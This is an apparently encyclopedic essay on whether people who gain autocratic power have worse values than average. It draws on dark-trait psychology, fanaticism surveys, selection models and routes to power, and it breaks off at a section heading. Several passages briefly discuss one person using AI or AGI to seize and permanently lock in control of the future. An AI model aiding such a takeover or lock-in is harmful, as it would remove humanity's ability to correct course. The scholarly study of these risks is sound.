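# Do Dictators Have Worse Values Than Other People, and What Would That Mean for the Long-Run Future?

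## The question, and what "worse values" could mean

A dictator, or autocrat, is a ruler whose decisions no court, legislature, electorate or rival can reliably block or reverse. Historians and psychologists have long asked whether the people who reach that position care about different things from everybody else, or whether the position itself mostly explains how they behave. The question also interests philosophers and researchers who study the long-run future, because they worry that advanced technology might let one person take control of the world and keep it. That person's values could then shape nearly everything that happened afterwards, so it would matter a great deal whether they were likely to be worse than the values that would otherwise have guided events.

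William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on the long-run future, argues that the process of becoming a global dictator selects for Machiavellianism, sadism and similar traits, so whoever succeeded would probably have worse values than is ideal. One reply accepts that this has been true historically but objects to the comparison with the ideal, since practically everyone's values fall short of it. On this view, the relevant comparison is with the average person, and it is unproven that a dictator's values would be worse, partly because a takeover that relied on AI might reward different traits from one that relied on soldiers.

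The reply is right about the standard to use. Whether its other claims are correct depends on evidence about how people win power and what they do with it.

The claim that dictators are worse people is also easy to confuse with the claim that rule by any one person is worse. The reason for the second claim is that a sole ruler has nobody to argue with, trade with or answer to. Someone could reject the first claim entirely and still dread a future under the permanent rule of one randomly chosen person.

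### Which rulers count

Dictatorships differ in who could remove the ruler and in how the ruler got the job. In a personal dictatorship, such as Idi Amin's Uganda, the army, the police and the courts answer to one man. In a military regime, a group of officers is in charge, as in Argentina after the coup of 1976. In a one-party state, the party's own bodies fill the top posts, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death. Hereditary rule passes power down within a family, openly in Saudi Arabia and in practice in North Korea. Real regimes mix these kinds, and some lack a dictator in the strict sense of a ruler whom nobody can block. Nikita Khrushchev headed a dictatorship, but his colleagues in the party leadership removed him in 1964.

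The distinction between kinds of dictator matters because they come to power in different ways. Taking power by killing rivals selects for ruthlessness in a way that inheriting a throne does not. If heirs were just as cruel as founders, the struggle for power would be a poor explanation of dictators' cruelty. The comparison is imperfect, though, because sons also share genes and a household with their fathers.

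Regimes also differ in how much of life they control. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the dangers of extreme ideologies, follows the political scientist Juan Linz in placing regimes on a scale from open to closed. Liberal democracy is at the open end. Authoritarian rule is in the middle, with one leader or party holding power but tolerating some private life. Totalitarian rule, at the closed end, adds complete ideological control and mass mobilisation, and leaves almost no private life. Stalin's Soviet Union and wartime Nazi Germany were totalitarian, but most authoritarian regimes never go that far. A regime's place on the scale is weak evidence about its ruler's aims. A ruler who only wants to stay in office and get rich has limited reason to care what people believe in private.

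### Values, and four things that resemble them

A person's values, or terminal preferences, are what they want for its own sake, as opposed to what they do under pressure or as a means to something else. An outside observer can mistake personality, beliefs, competence or conduct for values.

Personality is the hardest of these to separate out. Stalin very likely had elevated dark traits, yet he repeatedly risked his life and freedom for communist goals, as *What is malevolence?* points out in its survey of research on such traits. Hitler avoided meat on moral grounds, and at dinner he described animal slaughter in gruesome detail to discourage his colleagues from eating meat. So a callous man can sincerely hold an ideal that extends well beyond his own interests, and the communist ideal was impartial, at least in theory. The opposite combination is just as possible, since a ruler could be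 gentle with servants and weep at funerals while sincerely believing that heretics ought to burn.

Beliefs are more obviously distinct from values. A ruler who wants everyone fed can still starve a province by trusting a false theory of farming. The harm a ruler does also depends on competence, so a spiteful ruler who can't organise anything may do less damage than an indifferent one with an excellent civil service. Conduct depends on circumstances too. A ruler who is willing to have the opposition shot may leave it alone because foreign lenders are watching, and one who hates bloodshed may order killings because he expects to be killed otherwise.

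*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the distinction between intended and accidental harm matters more the further ahead one looks. Its tally of historical atrocities excludes accidental famines because, it argues, intentional killing reveals the most about terminal preferences, and terminal preferences best predict future harm. It attributes the dramatic fall in deaths from starvation and infectious disease since 1800 to technology making people better at getting what they want. If this trend continues far enough, most of the remaining harm will be harm that somebody powerful intends. The researcher David Althaus adds that future disagreements may be much less about practical questions, such as how to create jobs, and much more about differences in terminal values.

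This seems broadly correct, but it assumes that rulers will use the better knowledge available to them. A dictator whom nobody dares to correct could stay wrong about farming for a very long time.

### The dark traits

No questionnaire measures terminal preferences directly, but psychologists have studied a family of unpleasant personality traits at length. Most of the evidence about dictators' values concerns these traits.

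Psychologists call narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy the dark triad. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, a need for admiration and little empathy. Machiavellianism is seeing other people as fit for exploitation and habitually manipulating them for one's own ends. Psychopathy combines callousness (little guilt and little emotional response to the suffering of others) with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. The dark tetrad adds sadism, the tendency to enjoy causing or watching suffering.

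Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, use the tetrad as their working definition of malevolence. *What is malevolence?* defines it more broadly, as a tendency to disvalue, or fail to value, other people's well-being. Both works treat malevolence as a matter of degree. Many people flatter their bosses and enjoy seeing a politician they dislike suffer a small mishap. Far fewer would enjoy watching torture, or would kill old friends to make their position safer, and Althaus and Baumann reserve "malevolent" for people near that end of the scale.

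People who score high on one dark trait are more likely to score high on the others, and a statistical model can account for much of this overlap with a single underlying factor. Intelligence researchers similarly use a general factor, *g*, to account for why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 2018 the psychologist Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed such a factor for the dark traits and named it the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. *What is malevolence?* quotes their description of D as a "tendency to ruthlessly pursue one's own interests", even when this harms others or is done in order to harm them, together with beliefs that justify doing so. On this view, spite, sadism and the other dark traits are expressions of one general disposition, although D does not capture everything about any of them.

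The short test for D has 16 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the kind statements scored in reverse. Someone who agrees with every dark statement and disagrees with every kind one would average 4. That score is at the 97th percentile on the researchers' public website, so about 3% of test-takers score that high or higher. More than two million people have taken the site's tests, but they chose to be tested for dark traits, so they are not a representative sample of humanity.

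### Why the traits are only a proxy

A high score on these scales changes the odds about what somebody wants. It leaves a lot open, for several unrelated reasons.

Part of what the scales measure has little to do with values. The best-known instrument for psychopathy, Robert Hare's revised checklist, groups its 20 items into two factors. One covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other impulsivity, reactive anger and lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think somebody high on cruelty and low on impulsivity is probably more dangerous than somebody high on both, because the impulsive person is more likely to wreck his own career. A total score combines the two factors, so it obscures the difference one would most want to know about in a head of state.

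People also don't always endorse the traits they have. *What is malevolence?* describes a study in which even participants with relatively high levels of dark traits rated those traits below the midpoint for likeability. But the proposed syndrome of malignant narcissism includes, by definition, sadism that the person accepts as part of who he is. This difference matters for the long run because of reflection, in which people revise their values in the light of better information, argument and advice. A man might choose to be rid of cruelty he dislikes if he could, but he probably wouldn't give up cruelty he is proud of.

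Self-deception also makes it hard to identify a person's values. People who know they are evil and enjoy it seem to be uncommon. Highly narcissistic people often believe their own story, in which they alone can save the world and their critics deserve what they get. *What is malevolence?* gives the example of the cult leader Amy Carlson, who told followers that she was an incarnation of "Mother God" but on at least two occasions broke down and admitted that she was an ordinary human being. The admissions suggest that she believed the story the rest of the time. The scales can't be used to determine whether such a person's values are those of the story or those of the ego it protects, and the person might not know either.

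Finally, most of the tests rely on self-report or interviews, where clever people can lie. Doctors and courts mostly see people who suffer from their traits or get caught, so a future dictator with good impulse control is unlikely to appear in medical or court records.

Still, the traits are worth considering. Callousness and sadism are close to being values, since a sadist wants other people's suffering for its own sake and a callous person gives other people's welfare little or no weight. Narcissism and Machiavellianism are less closely tied to values. They describe how someone sees himself and how he gets his way, and a vain, manipulative person may still have decent goals.

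### Fanaticism as another way to have bad values

A person who scores low on every dark trait can still want terrible things because of an ideology. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as the combination of three features, the "fanatical triad": absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence.

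The most dangerous form requires high levels of all three. The essay's example of someone missing one is a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs as probabilities and so remains open to changing his mind. Hatred provides the motive for mass harm, but it doesn't lead to that harm without a willingness to use violence. Strong moral conviction alone isn't enough. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he remained open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence.

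Fanatical movements often combine the two kinds of bad values. According to the essay, their leaders were frequently malignant narcissists, while many of their followers were ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. This gives reason to doubt that screening rulers for dark traits alone would be enough, since a true believer from the ranks might show no sign of psychopathy on any test and still carry out the movement's programme.

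Fanaticism may sometimes reflect false beliefs rather than bad values. Someone who thinks that a minority is plotting to destroy his people may only want his people to be safe. Better information ought to help in such cases if he would listen, but fanatical certainty largely consists of not listening. Some fanatical aims, however, don't depend on a factual mistake at all. Retributivism, the view that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer, becomes a terminal preference for suffering when someone holds it in an extreme form.

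That preference may be more common than one would hope. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. Some respondents agreed that if there were no hell, people ought to create one so that the wicked could suffer terribly without end, chose "forever" in a separate question about the right length for such unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. Respondents who gave all three answers made up between 11% and 14% of those surveyed in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

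Dai, a writer on AI and the philosophy of values, found some of the unfiltered results too extreme to believe and suspected random answers. The survey's analysts screened out inattentive respondents for their main figures, but Dai fairly points out that the Chinese sample had contained many more careless answers than the American and British ones, so the filtered Chinese data may be noisier too. The differences between countries therefore deserve little weight. Requiring three consistent answers makes it harder to dismiss the overall rate as random clicking, although agreeing with a statement about hell in a questionnaire is very different from acting to create one.

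### Worse than whom?

Saying that dictators have "worse" values requires a comparison group, such as random adults, elected leaders, or whoever would otherwise hold power. The answer can depend on which group is chosen.

Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of adults, 10% of elected leaders and 20% of dictators have seriously dark values. Dictators are then almost seven times as likely as a random adult to have such values, but only twice as likely as an elected leader. Now suppose that the realistic alternative to a given dictator is another general seeking power, and that 20% of such generals also have seriously dark values. The dictator is then no more likely to have such values than the alternative, so keeping him out of power would gain nothing in this respect.

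The right comparison group depends on the question. Random adults are the right group for asking whether dictators are unusual people. Elected leaders also wanted power and fought for it, so comparing dictators with them helps separate the effects of autocracy from those of ambition. For anyone deciding what to prevent, the relevant group is whoever would otherwise hold power, which may be a broad electorate, a rival autocrat or a committee. An electorate differs from a collection of random adults because its members must bargain with one another. If a future under an electorate looks better than a future under one randomly chosen member, the difference comes from how the members share power, so it is a reason to oppose one-person rule but not evidence that dictators have worse characters.

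Averages can also mislead because dictators' values vary. Althaus and Baumann name several rulers who rose within rather autocratic systems and seem to have been more benevolent than dictators like Hitler, Mao and Stalin: Marcus Aurelius in Rome, Atatürk in Turkey, Juan Carlos I in Spain, Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Gorbachev in the Soviet Union. Anyone making a claim about dictators in general has to allow for such cases and specify whether they mean the typical dictator or the worst few, since a few sadists could matter more for the future than slightly worse values on average.

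The random adult's values are arguably a low bar. *What is malevolence?* reports answers to the 16-item test from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Nearly 17% agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% would take a punch if someone they disliked received two, and about 12% rejected the statement that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. These percentages are not adjusted for who took part. Each also comes from a single question, and a person thinking of one hated ex-husband might well agree about "some people" while wishing everyone else well.

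Dai has a more general reason for pessimism. He argues that morality is largely a status game in which people espouse the values that win them standing in their group, and that few will admit this because talking about status lowers one's status. He also thinks the vast majority of people lack the raw cognitive capacity and the reasonable philosophical tradition they would need to reflect on their values in a positive way. If he is right, a random adult could not be safely trusted with unlimited power either, and calling a ruler's values "worse than average" is a serious criticism only if average values are decent.

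One possible answer is that status explains what people profess but doesn't settle what they want. Someone who makes a show of their morality may still have a stable concern for others. Even if people profess that concern only to gain status, their desire for approval gives them a reason to be generous. A dictator whom nobody may criticise has lost that reason. So if ordinary decency depends on an audience, dictators could behave much worse than other people, with little of the difference due to who they were before they gained power. That would support the claim that power makes people worse and weaken the claim that dictators were worse people to begin with.

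*What is malevolence?* argues that even if the people in control of transformative AI were no more malevolent than the general population, there would be a real risk of one of them behaving malevolently. So there is reason for concern even if dictators have ordinary values, though the risk would be greater if their values were worse than average.

### By what standard?

Calling some values worse than others seems to require a theory of what is good, and people disagree about that. Utilitarians, Kantians, Confucians and Catholics would rank many rulers differently. On some questions, people disagree so deeply that it would be unfair to hold a ruler's answer against him. Examples are how to weigh liberty against equality and whether a larger population is better than a smaller, happier one.

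Cruelty (wanting others to suffer) and indifference (not caring whether they do) are bad according to nearly every moral view that anybody defends. Althaus and Baumann rely on this agreement when they call keeping malevolent people out of power robustly positive on "almost all moral perspectives". The main exception is retributivism, which approves of some suffering as deserved. But even retributivists mostly want the punishment to fit the offence, and they object to hurting the innocent.

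A cruel ruler could make the future worse than an indifferent one could. An indifferent ruler with the resources of a whole world might use them to build monuments to himself, and everyone else would lose the good lives those resources could have supported. A cruel ruler might use some of them to make people suffer, which is worse than wasting them. The phrase "worse values" covers both cruelty and indifference, and people who make arguments about dictators often don't say which they mean.

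We also can't use the agreement about cruelty to rank milder differences. On a very demanding moral view, only a narrow range of futures comes anywhere near the best. An average person's plans for the universe might then achieve a tiny fraction of the possible value, and an indifferent dictator's plans slightly less. Anyone who holds this view will be less interested in the difference between dictators and ordinary people than in how far both fall short of the ideal. The cruel dictator remains a separate case, because his future could have negative value.

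### Lock-in and long-run value distortion

Past dictators died and their successors changed course, so their bad values did limited damage in the long run. Lock-in would remove that limit. MacAskill, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, describes it as a state in which some institution or set of values indefinitely closes down the possibilities open to future civilisation. Good values could be locked in too. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as humans across the board) would make lock-in far easier, because people could write goals into such a system, keep many backup copies and use error correction to stop the goals from drifting. If the locked-in values were worse than those that would otherwise have guided the future, the result would be long-run value distortion. Let *p* be the chance that a dictator's values become permanent, *A* the worth of the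 future under whoever would otherwise have shaped it, and *D* its worth under the dictator. The expected loss from the dictator's taking power is then *p* × (*A* − *D*). This loss is small if a monstrous ruler's regime is sure to collapse within a decade, or if a permanent ruler's values are about as good as the alternative.

### The argument in steps

The case that dictators' values threaten the long-run future has five premises, which concern selection, corruption, conduct, persistence, and the effect on the future's worth. Selection and corruption are separate routes to the same result, so the argument can hold even if one of them fails. The premise about conduct provides evidence for both. If dictators' bad values did not persist, or did not greatly affect the future's worth, they would still be terrible for the people alive at the time but would not distort the long run.

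1. **Selection.** The people who seek and win autocratic power have worse values, on average, than the comparison group.
2. **Corruption.** Holding that power makes a person's values worse than they were before.
3. **Conduct as evidence.** What dictators have done reflects what they wanted for its own sake, and doesn't merely reflect their situation, their mistakes or their fear of losing power.
4. **Persistence.** The values of a ruler who took control of the world could stay in charge for a very long time, and reflection would not improve them much.
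5. **Effect on the future's worth.** A future that such values directed would be worth much less than the future that would otherwise have happened.

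## Whether the struggle for power selects worse people

Plato gave an early version of the selection argument in the *Republic*. He thought good people don't want to rule, since they don't much want the money or honours that come with it, and agree to do it mainly to avoid being ruled by someone worse. His ideal rulers are philosophers who take turns governing. Each "drudges in politics" when his turn comes and regards the work as necessary rather than fine. *Dark Personalities in Power* (Carson, 2022), a thesis on how institutions help people with dark traits to rise, quotes this passage at the start. Producing philosopher-rulers would take a complete reorganisation of society, beginning with the re-education of every child under ten, whereas in ordinary societies power mostly goes to people who want it.

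That alone doesn't make rulers worse than other people. Someone who cares a great deal about others has good reason to seek power, for example to abolish slavery. The argument works only if wanting power, or being good at getting it, goes with bad values more often than with good ones.

### Hayek's reasons

In *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1944) tried to show that this premise holds in totalitarian states. He was arguing against people who thought totalitarianism had turned out so badly in Germany only because thugs happened to establish it, and that decent people could run the same system for the common good.

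Hayek gave three reasons why the mass movement behind a dictator would probably draw on the worst people in a society. First, he thought educated people disagree more about values, so a large group with uniform views will form around cruder tastes. Second, the leader can add the docile and gullible, who accept any creed they hear loudly and often enough. Third, people agree more easily on hating an enemy than on any positive task, so a leader who wants total loyalty will give them an enemy. The Nazis did this with the Jews, and the Bolsheviks with the kulaks, the better-off peasants.

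All of this is about followers, and the point about education is weak even for them. Professors and farmhands agree that murdering children is wrong, so widely shared values needn't be low ones. The point about enemies is more plausible, and it applies somewhat to leaders too, because a politician who refuses to stir up hatred gives up an effective way to recruit followers.

In a separate argument about the people at the top, Hayek says that a totalitarian state needs a lot of cruel and deceitful work done. People with ordinary scruples don't want to do it, so "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". His examples are the Gestapo, the concentration camps and the Ministry of Propaganda. Jobs there were unsuitable for anyone with humane feelings, but they led to the highest positions in the state. He cites the economist Frank Knight, who thought that people who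 dislike power were about as likely to end up running such a state as an extremely tender-hearted person was to become the whipping-master on a slave plantation.

This seems right about police chiefs and camp commandants, but it's less clear what it implies about dictators' values. The ideal subordinate Hayek describes has no moral convictions of his own, because they might get in the way of the leader's orders. Someone who rose this way would be indifferent to other people rather than eager to hurt them, and indifference is less dangerous. This kind of selection also can't explain the regime's founder, because it requires a regime that already exists. Hayek's only argument about founders is that a totalitarian dictator must soon choose between ignoring ordinary morals and failing, which gives the unscrupulous an advantage. He adds that the socialist parties of Germany and Italy had been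 too attached to democratic ideals to do what their own programmes required, which left the opportunity to people with fewer inhibitions.

Hayek concedes that a country that became totalitarian without violence might get a better type of leader, although he doubts that the system would be much more tolerable in the end. So even on his account, the size of the selection effect depends on how the ruler gains power.

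### Wanting power and being able to win it

Althaus and Baumann argue that the struggle for power selects worse people, without relying on a theory of collectivism. Dark traits, especially narcissism and Machiavellianism, often come with an obsession with power and fame, so people who have them are more likely to enter the struggle. Some of these traits may also help them win. In an unstable country without the rule of law, anyone reluctant to commit murder or betray friends is at a considerable disadvantage.

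Carson cites a study by Peterson and Palmer in which people with dark traits reported more political ambition than others. Carson adds that such people are more willing to lie, bully and destroy a rival's reputation, and that many are also charming and self-confident. Carson expects them to do best where the top job brings large rewards and the rules for getting it are loose, as in a country just out of a civil war, with a weak government and no free press.

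The two advantages multiply. Suppose that 3% of adults have seriously dark values, that they are twice as likely as other people to seek power, and that when they seek it they are twice as likely as other seekers to win. They would then make up about 11% of the winners, nearly four times their share of the population, though most winners would still not have seriously dark values.

### How far a small correlation goes

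The same reasoning works for values that vary by degree. Suppose that benevolence and success in gaining power both follow bell curves across the population (technically, they are jointly normal), with a correlation of −*r*, so that more benevolent people tend to be slightly less successful. Suppose also that only the most successful person in every million gains real power.

In a bell curve, the top one in a million are on average about 4.95 standard deviations above the mean. Each standard deviation of success goes with *r* standard deviations less benevolence, so the winners' mean benevolence is 4.95*r* standard deviations below that of the population. If *r* is 0.3, the gap is about 1.5 standard deviations, and the typical winner is less benevolent than roughly 93% of people. If *r* is only 0.07, the gap is 0.35 standard deviations, and he is less benevolent than about 64%.

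Individual winners vary a lot around these means, because success explains only a small part of the variation in benevolence. When *r* is 0.3, the winners' benevolence has a standard deviation of about 0.95, and about 6% of them are more benevolent than the average person.

| Correlation *r* | Winners' mean benevolence (standard deviations below average) | Winners who are better than the average person | Winners who are among the worst 1% of people |
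|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.07 | 0.35 | 36% | 2.4% |
| 0.16 | 0.79 | 21% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 6% | 19% |

The last column may matter most if the danger to the future comes mainly from a few very cruel rulers. With a correlation of 0.3, people from the worst 1% are nineteen times as common among winners as in the population, and even a correlation of 0.07 more than doubles their share.

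One of several fragile assumptions is that the relationship between benevolence and success stays the same at the extremes. Researchers measure correlations among fairly ordinary people, and a trait that helps someone become a manager might get him killed if he had far more of it. The error could also go the other way, if ruthlessness is of little use in most careers but decisive in the last few steps to supreme power.

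The assumption that one person in a million succeeds matters less than it seems to. If one in a thousand succeeded, the multiplier would fall from 4.95 to about 3.4, so with *r* at 0.3 the winners would still average a full standard deviation below the mean. It is harder to know which population *r* describes. Becoming dictator of a country depends heavily on luck, such as being born there, being male and commanding the right regiment at the right time, so the correlation between success and any personality trait would be very small across all of humanity. If *r* comes from a contest among serious contenders, it applies only to them, and the multiplier should reflect their number, which might be a few hundred.

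Finally, the model is about benevolence, but the evidence is about traits used as proxies for it. If a dark trait correlates at 0.3 with success and 0.5 with bad values, and values and success are not otherwise connected, then bad values correlate with success at only 0.15. The winners' values would be about 0.74 standard deviations worse than average rather than 1.5.

### What studies of leadership have found

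Psychologists have mostly measured these correlations in businesses and among students. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined 92 independent samples and found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Landay and Harms later wrote in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the correlation was far smaller than press coverage suggests, and that it appeared when they looked at men. It still worried them, because it implies that organisations are failing to screen such men out.

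Carson cites much more dramatic figures, from studies that classed 16% to 21% of business leaders as psychopaths, compared with about 1% of the population. If one person in a thousand becomes a business leader of that rank, the bell-curve model would need a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 to produce such shares. That is hard to reconcile with Landay and colleagues' weak correlation. The studies probably used unusual samples or loose definitions of a psychopath, although the model could also fail near the top.

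*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined 18 samples with 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.12 between narcissism and emerging as a leader, or 0.16 after correcting for measurement error. Emerging as a leader typically meant only that strangers rated a person highly on leadership after a group discussion with no appointed leader, or that assessors judged a candidate to have leadership potential.

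The corrected correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known the person longer. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, but the difference fits an earlier study by the psychologist Delroy Paulhus. Members of his discussion groups described narcissists as confident and entertaining after one meeting, but as hostile, arrogant and cold several weeks later.

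Grijalva and colleagues also found that extraversion could account for the whole effect. Narcissists tend to be outgoing and assertive, and outgoing people tend to become leaders. Among equally extraverted people, narcissists had no advantage. But a process that picks extraverts will still pick more narcissists than a lottery would, so the overall correlation is the relevant one for predicting who ends up in power. The better reason for caution is that narcissism is only weakly related to values.

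Other results go against the selection argument. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (Conard, 2020) found that leaders were less Machiavellian and more agreeable than other people. When Conard controlled for the overlap among traits, only extraversion, openness and dominance predicted who became a leader.

*People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest counter-evidence. Most earlier studies measured personality and power at the same time, so they couldn't show whether nasty people in power had been nasty before they gained it. Anderson and colleagues used personality tests that students at American universities had taken before starting their careers, then contacted the same people about 14 years later to find out how much power they had at work. They measured power by influence over decisions, control over subordinates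 and rank in the organisation.

In the first of two studies, with 457 people, the standardised effect of disagreeableness on later power was 0.045 (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). In the second, with 214 people, it was 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.15). Extraversion had an effect of about 0.25 in both. In the second study, 540 co-workers also rated the participants, so the result doesn't depend on disagreeable people judging their own power accurately.

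The co-workers' ratings helped explain why disagreeable people reached the top about as often as agreeable people. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, and those who intimidated others had more power. But disagreeable people were also less generous and less concerned about their colleagues, which lost them about as much power as intimidation gained them.

These results are strong evidence against a correlation as high as 0.3 in offices, since 0.3 lies well outside both intervals. They don't exclude a correlation of 0.07, and even 0.07 has noticeable effects when selection is very strong. If the correlation were 0.14, the top of the first study's interval, the one-in-a-million winner would be about 0.7 standard deviations more disagreeable than average. So the weak positive correlation in the meta-analyses is compatible with the lack of a detectable effect in Anderson's samples. Together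 they suggest that ordinary careers select for dark traits slightly, if at all.

### Whether office results carry over to coups and purges

Anderson and colleagues left open whether disagreeableness helps in settings where relationships matter little. According to Medical Xpress (2020), Anderson also cautioned that the findings don't directly address electoral politics, but added that strong alliances matter for power in every area of life and that disagreeable politicians may have trouble keeping them.

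In an office, generosity helps people gain power because colleagues are free to withhold their help. They can ignore a bully's emails, complain about him or take another job, and he can't have his rivals arrested. When a contest turns violent, supporters who fear for their families will obey somebody they hate, and a contender who is willing to kill can get rid of rivals whom an office bully would have to outmanoeuvre. Fear would then replace some of the goodwill that a contender needs in a company, so being disliked would harm him less and aggression would help him more.

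One finding seems to count against this. Anderson and colleagues asked whether disagreeable people did better in workplaces with harsh, suspicious and selfish cultures, and found no statistically significant difference. However, the estimate in the larger study leaned in that direction, and its interval only just included zero. The average participant also rated their workplace at about 3 on a seven-point scale of combativeness, and we can't learn much about the Soviet leadership in the 1930s from even the worst of these workplaces.

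There is a better case for expecting alliances to matter in violent politics. Nobody seizes a country alone. A plotter needs people who will keep his secret and take part in the coup, and followers may desert a leader who is likely to have them shot afterwards. So violence probably strengthens selection for dark traits, but only up to a point, because a man whom nobody can trust at all will usually fail in an army as well as in a company.

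### What each route to power rewards

Rulers reach autocratic power by several routes, which select for different traits. Nearly all of these routes require help from many other people, though AI might one day reduce that need.

**Coups.** In a typical coup, a small group of officers must keep a secret, trust one another and act within hours. They must be brave enough to risk execution and willing to betray a commander. But each has to believe that the others won't betray him, so a reputation for treachery is a handicap until the coup succeeds. Afterwards the plotters need one another less, and the most treacherous may do best in the struggle that follows. Plotters' aims also vary widely. The Portuguese officers who overthrew a dictatorship in 1974 allowed free elections a year later. This is also a form of selection, because the officers with the best values may hand power back and so never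 become dictators.

The struggle for power probably selects more strongly for ruthlessness in countries with frequent coups. A ruler who refuses to kill suspected plotters is more likely to lose his office or his life, and eventually someone with fewer scruples takes over. But some of what looks like selection is learning. A man who would have spared his rivals as the country's first ruler might kill them if he came to power after seeing four predecessors overthrown or killed.

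**Civil war and revolution.** The case for a strong selection effect is best here. The leader of an armed movement has to order deaths for years, often including those of rivals on his own side, and Althaus and Baumann single out revolutions as a condition that helps malevolent people rise. Yet a purely selfish person would do much better to wait and join whichever side was winning than to join a small rebel movement, so the early members, from whom the leaders usually come, tend to be believers. Revolution may therefore select for fanaticism at least as strongly as for callousness. It can also select for people with admirable convictions, such as George Washington, who gave up his command after leading a successful rebellion.

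**Promotion within a ruling party** is the route that best fits Hayek's account, and it has many steps, so small advantages compound. If a ruthless official has a 20% better chance than a decent one at each of ten promotions, he is about six times as likely to reach the top. Carson argues that Stalin's dark traits gave him a decisive edge in the loosely organised institutions of the early Soviet Union. As general secretary, Stalin controlled appointments. He joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally turned on Bukharin. He had all four killed, but only years after he had beaten them. He won the party through patience, manipulation and a willingness to drop allies, which are closer to Machiavellianism than to a taste for violence.

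Colleagues who have known a candidate for years ought to be harder to fool than strangers. Lenin did see the danger, and dictated a note recommending that the party remove Stalin as general secretary, but the other leaders kept him on. People further away did worse. Althaus and Baumann quote Churchill's remark that poor Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he was wrong about Stalin. (He may have had diplomatic reasons for such remarks.)

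The same party chose very differently after Stalin's death. His colleagues had lived in fear for years, and the candidate who frightened them most was Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. They had him arrested and shot, and Khrushchev, who was far less murderous than Stalin, became leader. Committee members who expect to live under the leader they choose have a strong interest in picking someone who won't kill them. So party promotion can select against cruelty, at least towards the committee, if the members can act together before any one candidate controls the police.

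**Erosion of an elected office.** Some rulers win a fair election and then take over the courts, the press and the electoral commission. The election rewards charm and confidence. Voters may be easy to impress because they know candidates mainly from a distance, rather like the raters who had known a narcissist for less than a week. Once in office, most leaders have some opportunity to weaken the limits on their power, and those who become dictators are the ones who use it. This probably selects for a strong wish to keep power and a low regard for rules. It requires much less personal violence than a civil war, so there is less reason to expect sadism or extreme callousness.

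Of all the routes to power, inheritance comes closest to a random draw. Althaus and Baumann observe that hereditary monarchs, like officials chosen by lot, are just as likely to be malevolent as the general population. They think this may be better than a fierce competition that favours the ruthless.

"Exactly" is slightly too strong, because the founder's children share his genes. Althaus and Baumann put the genetic share of the variation in adult personality at roughly 30% to 50%. Suppose that a founder is 1.5 standard deviations less benevolent than average, as in the example with *r* at 0.3, and that the other parent is average. A child gets half of its genes from the founder, so it should be only about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations below average, and the founder's grandchildren about half that far below. This calculation leaves out the effects of growing up in a dictator's household,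 which could be considerable. It also assumes that genetic effects add up, which probably overstates the resemblance. Even so, most of the founder's shortfall in benevolence should disappear within a generation if selection caused it.

Real successions are often less automatic. Ottoman princes fought and killed their brothers for the throne, so their successions were closer to civil wars with very few contenders. Elsewhere the old ruler or the family picks among several sons and may well pick the toughest. A gentle heir is also more likely to lose the throne, so heirs who reign for decades are less likely to be gentle than heirs in general. Inheritance is random with respect to character only where a fixed rule names the heir and nobody seriously challenges the result.

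### Why elected leaders are the harder comparison

Winning a national election is also very rare, so if selection for power made dictators worse than the average person, it could have done the same to presidents and prime ministers. Suppose that dictators and elected leaders are both one in a million, with correlations of *r*<sub>D</sub> and *r*<sub>E</sub>. The gap between their average values is then 4.95 × (*r*<sub>D</sub> − *r*<sub>E</sub>) standard deviations. If the correlations are equal, the gap is zero, no matter how much worse than the average person both groups are.

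There are reasons to expect *r*<sub>E</sub> to be smaller. Candidates in a democracy, like office workers, need allies who are free to leave them, and journalists and opponents have an incentive to expose their past misdeeds. Althaus and Baumann think it plausible that democracies select for more trustworthy and benevolent leaders, and that a good selection procedure could even make leaders less malevolent than the population as a whole. But they worry that highly combative politics weakens this advantage. Landay and Harms found that organisations don't screen out men with psychopathic tendencies, which is a reason not to expect too much of elections.

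Any value for *r*<sub>D</sub> is largely a guess, because nobody can give personality tests to a representative sample of would-be coup leaders, and ratings of actual rulers provide only a rough check. If the office studies are a fair guide to elections, *r*<sub>E</sub> might be between 0.05 and 0.1. If violence raises the correlation to between 0.2 and 0.3, dictators who fought their way to power would be, on average, 0.5 to 1.25 standard deviations worse than elected leaders. For dictators who inherited power under a fixed rule, the gap could easily go the other way, since only the elected leader had to compete for power. A country might then have a king with better values than its neighbour's president and still be worse off because it has no way to remove him.

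## What studies of rulers' personalities show

If the struggle for power selects for dark traits, autocrats should score higher on them than other politicians. This is hard to check because heads of government rarely take personality tests for researchers, so researchers ask other people to fill in the questionnaire about the ruler. Most of them know him only from his public record, though a few have known him personally.

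### Expert ratings of fourteen strongmen

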